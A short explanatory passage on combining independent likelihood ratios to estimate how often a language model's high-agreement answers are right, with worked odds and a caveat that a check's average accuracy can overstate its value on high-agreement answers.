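You can multiply the likelihood ratios of two kinds of evidence if they are independent among right answers and among wrong ones. Suppose a check passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 3. GPT-4.1 mini's high-agreement answers had odds of 1.78 of being right, or a 64% chance. Passing the check would raise the odds to 5.3 and the chance to 84%.

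But wrong answers with high agreement are often harder to catch. If the check passes 60% of them, its ratio for high-agreement answers is only 1.5, and the chance that such an answer is correct rises to 73%. The second check therefore needs a separate test on labelled high-agreement answers, because its average performance on all answers can overstate its usefulness for these.
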